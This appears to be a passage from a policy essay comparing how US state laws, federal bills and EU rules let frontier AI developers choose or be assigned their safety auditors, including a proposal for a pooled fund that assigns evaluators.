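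Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already put safety and reporting duties on large developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly audit as a significant step further. The law applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations and, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI both qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

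Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 1 January 2028, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Since the developer hires the auditor, it also chooses the auditor. The Act gives the state no power to approve, refuse or replace the auditor, and the developer can hire a different one each year without explaining why. A maker of medical devices in the EU has less freedom, since it must use an approved certifier and disclose any earlier refusal.

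The Act limits whom the developer may hire. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", and neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. An auditor who owned shares in the developer would clearly have a financial interest in it. The Act does not define the term, so it is much less clear whether Accenture, which earns money by helping other companies adopt Anthropic's model, would have one in Anthropic.

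The developer also writes most of the standard that the auditor applies. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the precautions. A developer that promises little therefore gives the auditor little to check. Enclosure commissioners similarly carried out Acts that the promoters had drafted.

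Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, although another clause implies that an unredacted copy may sometimes reach them.

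An honest auditor could still learn a great deal. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. The audit report must assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit. But the Act protects safety staff who report a danger only if they report it to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who told the auditor instead would have to rely on other laws for protection.

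Illinois already has something like a pooled fund, because each large developer must pay a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. That money pays for officials, and the legislature could raise the fee to pay for auditors too. As in the Gujarat example, this would change little as long as developers still chose their auditors.

### California and Connecticut

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Nobody has to hire an IVO, but a developer can choose and pay one. Under the law, an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", provided the payment does not depend on the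 result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest. This gives the state a form of dismissal, similar to European governments' power over notified bodies. Developers will have some influence over the criteria, because the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

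CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the versions that legislators dropped. One would have set up a state commission on AI safety standards. Another would have required courts to presume, in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model, that a developer with a certificate from an approved private body had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final Act makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

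The second law, AB 1405, covers audits that check whether an AI system complies with state law. From 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. Auditors may not take or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for twelve months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The final version lets auditors start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

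Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state select up to five IVOs for a pilot scheme. Kalkar and colleagues describe the scheme as voluntary, and report that a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil lawsuit. The company presumably chooses among the selected IVOs, and the legal benefit gives it a reason to choose the most lenient, but the state should be able to monitor so few organisations fairly easily. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Ohio has been considering a voluntary licence.

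### The bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would make assessments compulsory twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June, would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. It would also override some state AI laws. Neither had passed by October, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

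A licence determines who may do the work but not who gets a particular job. Unless Congress added a rule for assigning evaluators, a developer would probably choose among the licensed firms, as European device makers choose among notified bodies. The government could withdraw a bad evaluator's licence, but it might hesitate if only a few firms were licensed.

The discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without that protection, evaluators might refuse the work, as the big rating agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings in offering documents when Congress tried to make them liable for mistakes. But the protection would also cover careless evaluators, and French courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been careless over the PIP breast implants. If developers choose the evaluator and the people harmed cannot sue it, the licensing body has to provide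 almost all the discipline.

Developers are trying to shape the federal rules too. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found that "imminent catastrophic risk is posed". Under such a law, even an excellent evaluation could find serious problems that led to no government action because they fell below this threshold.

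### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models.

Under the Code, the company appoints its outside evaluator. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting twenty working days. The second exception is sensible for a small field, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. A public call at least makes this easier to catch.

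Article 92 of the AI Act comes much closer to assignment. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or if the company has not supplied enough information to show that it complies. The Commission "may decide to appoint independent experts" to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum is €90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

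The company has no say in who these experts are. But Article 92 is a power to investigate, and most models will never be investigated under it. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin only in August 2026. When there is no investigation, an evaluator chosen by the company will do the outside testing, and the Commission will have to decide, partly from that evaluator's work, whether it needs to send its own experts.

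The table sets out who picks the auditor under each of these rules.

| Rule | Status | Who approves auditors | Who picks one | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Nobody | The developer | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | A state agency | The developer | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register by 2029 | A state agency keeps the register | The company that buys the audit | No |
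| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, as a pilot | The state, up to five | Presumably the company | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Probably the developer | Yes, twice a year |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably the developer | Yes, twice a year |
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025 | Nobody | The developer | For signatories, with exceptions |
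| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | The Commission | The Commission | Only when the Commission orders it |

### Proposals that let developers choose

Some researchers would let developers keep choosing their auditors and try to limit the resulting harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give the fullest plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. They grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. The best current practice is level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

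Proposals to protect auditors' independence would require them to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period before moving between industry and auditing jobs, in either direction. An earlier version of AB 1405 included a similar cooling-off rule, but the bill passed without it.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. If every auditor insisted on the same access and the same right to publish, a developer could not give the job to whoever accepted less. That would have helped the evaluators who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and then accepted weaker terms. But even with standard terms, a developer could still pick an auditor whose judgement it expected to like, such as one who sincerely thinks the risks are exaggerated.

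They seem aware of the problem, since they call for other ways of paying auditors to be "urgently explored", and they want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to check auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. Such a body would make lenient reports riskier for auditors. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which have since begun working with developers under the kind of arrangement the paper proposes to regulate.

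The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The evaluator should at a minimum be able to put any question to the model, and ideally see its internal workings. Kalkar and colleagues add that the standard would recuse anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does.

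AEF-1 applies only after a developer has let an evaluator in. Adan and colleagues studied a related problem in twelve African evaluation projects. When African researchers designed the tests but others controlled the computers, money or access to models, the researchers never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and most of the projects were not audits of a developer. The finding still matters for assignment, because an evaluator chosen by an outsider may have to run every test on the developer's machines.

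*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and colleagues published in September 2026, is about assessors who work inside AI companies. Four of its eight authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people are coming to think of independent evaluation as work done inside a developer on the developer's terms, and they cite *Embedded Assessments* as an example. They fear that evaluators would then study the questions developers care about and neglect the needs of everyone else who uses AI.

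### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing among several bodies the powers that a developer now holds. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and review the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed in the same body but governed separately, would collect money from developers, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor IVOs could help govern the administrator.

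A law would require developers to pay for evaluations in advance, as American drug companies have had to pay towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992. The fee would depend on how much work the evaluation was likely to involve. Part of it would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto that work. The reserve would pay for back-checks, which Gujarat dropped when it made random assignment permanent.

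IVOs would compete for each job by submitting a plan that set out the audit question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee with fixed-term members would judge the plans on quality, security and staffing, then compare prices only among those that passed. This should help avoid the low fees that damaged English council audit, as long as the fund collects enough to pay for good plans.

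The developer could challenge the choice over "a documented conflict or qualification gap", but could not choose a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Gujarat rewarded auditors for accuracy, which is harder to do for AI audits because there is often no second measurement to compare with. Kalkar and colleagues would instead let quality reviews influence who gets future assignments.

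They also want IVOs to examine ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and would eventually require companies that use these tools to pay into the fund. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have a professional interest in a larger market for evaluators. They acknowledge that most of the bodies their plan needs do not exist yet.

Developers could create a voluntary fund sooner, and Anthropic would then not need to pay Accenture directly. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people may post on Meta's platforms. The trust, not Meta, employs the board members, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. An AI developer could let trustees like these choose its evaluators. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so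 Meta could let the money run out.

### One audit under the two systems

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff use it widely. Last year it released six models and tested two of them late. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied". One honest auditor might accept four of six as substantial compliance, while another might call the two late tests a material deviation.

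The developer influences the audit before it begins, because it wrote the framework it will be audited against. If it expects to be late again, it can weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. It then chooses the auditor. It can ask three firms how they interpret "substantially" and hire the one with the loosest interpretation. This can work even if all three are honest, just as an issuer can shop for a rating among honest agencies.

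During the audit, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor is entitled to everything "reasonably necessary", but the Act provides no quick way to settle a dispute about what that includes. The developer cannot cut the fee after a harsh report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. Besides avoiding embarrassment, it has another reason to want a mild report, because breaking its own framework can bring a penalty and the audit may be the best evidence of the breach. When the report arrives, the developer decides what to redact.

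Under the pooled fund, a standards body sets the minimum requirements for the evaluation, so the developer cannot make its task easier just by promising less, though it may try to influence that body. The developer pays its fee and can give technical advice on the job description, but has no vote on which IVO the committee chooses. If the committee chose an IVO that had called for stricter testing, the developer could not object to the IVO's strictness. It could object that the lead evaluator's husband owns shares in a competitor, if it had evidence.

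The developer's strongest remaining influence is over information. If it refuses to hand over the test logs, it has to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the logs have disappeared, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer does not pass the audit by hiding them. But an outsider cannot always tell what is missing. Kalkar and colleagues mention an audit of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency by the state's auditor general, whom neither the agency nor its outside data provider had chosen. The auditor general could not get complete and timely data because the agency depended on that company for it.

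The developer could also respond, fix the fault and be tested again. The fund administrator would pick an IVO panel to settle any dispute about the findings. The public might see less than in Illinois, where it gets the auditor's own report with parts removed. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publish only a structured statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. It would be better to combine the two by publishing the assigned evaluator's report and letting the oversight body decide what to redact.

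### Objections to assigning auditors

One objection is that too few people are qualified to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool is small and that many of the people in it already work for developers, as staff or as hired evaluators. They would spend some of the fund on training and on supporting new entrants, and would let several small organisations share a job.

The shortage is less severe if the law covers only the largest developers. Suppose five developers each needed two assessments a year on the scale of Apollo's project at OpenAI, which took six people four months. The ten assessments would take 240 person-months, or a year's work for twenty full-time evaluators, which is manageable. If the fund also covered thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, medicine or education, it could easily develop a backlog like the one in English council audits.

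A small pool also weakens assignment because the developer can use objections to narrow the choice. With eight qualified IVOs, for example, three might have staff who recently worked for the developer or own shares in it, and two might be busy evaluating a competitor, which leaves the administrator three to choose from. If the developer can find a documented conflict or a missing qualification at two of those, it has in effect picked its evaluator. The oversight body would therefore need to reject weak objections and perhaps limit how many a developer can make.

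Security is probably the developers' best argument for choosing their own evaluators. An assigned evaluator would bring strangers into a company whose model weights and research methods are worth billions, and some of them might evaluate a competitor next. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body vet the organisations and their staff, keep sensitive material in controlled rooms, and punish leaks with loss of designation and legal action. Vetting by a separate body would also remove the excuse for letting a developer reject individual evaluators, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff. But Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has yet established how much protection confidential information needs during an evaluation. Developers already accept some of this risk when they let in evaluators they have chosen, so the security argument supports strict vetting more than it supports letting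 developers choose.

The worry about political control is harder to answer. Whoever assigns evaluators could send hostile ones to a company the government dislikes and friendly ones to a company it favours. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body might sit outside government, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also want a public body to approve the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The PCAOB is a worrying model in this respect, since the SEC replaced all but one of its members in a short time. Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological bias to further research.

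A lottery would help. The committee could decide which bids were good enough and then draw the winner at random, as Gujarat does with its pollution auditors. A biased committee could still exclude evaluators it disliked, but it would have to give reasons, and it could not steer a particular evaluator to a particular company. The drawback is that the best-qualified bidder would sometimes lose.

The last objection is delay. Kalkar and colleagues think a finding about one version of a model should not carry over automatically to the next, and they report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If collecting bids took four weeks, hearing objections two, evaluating the model eight and dealing with the response four, the result would come after eighteen weeks. By then the developer would probably have released two more models.

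Appointing the evaluator takes six of those eighteen weeks. The administrator could save that time by assigning an IVO to a developer for two or three years, so that one is already in place when a new model arrives. Duflo and colleagues recommended longer assignments for complex work. The other twelve weeks would remain, but some new models might not need a full evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews at intervals, with extra checks after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring in between. An evaluator that stays for three years may grow too friendly with the developer's staff, but it would not need to please the developer to be reappointed.
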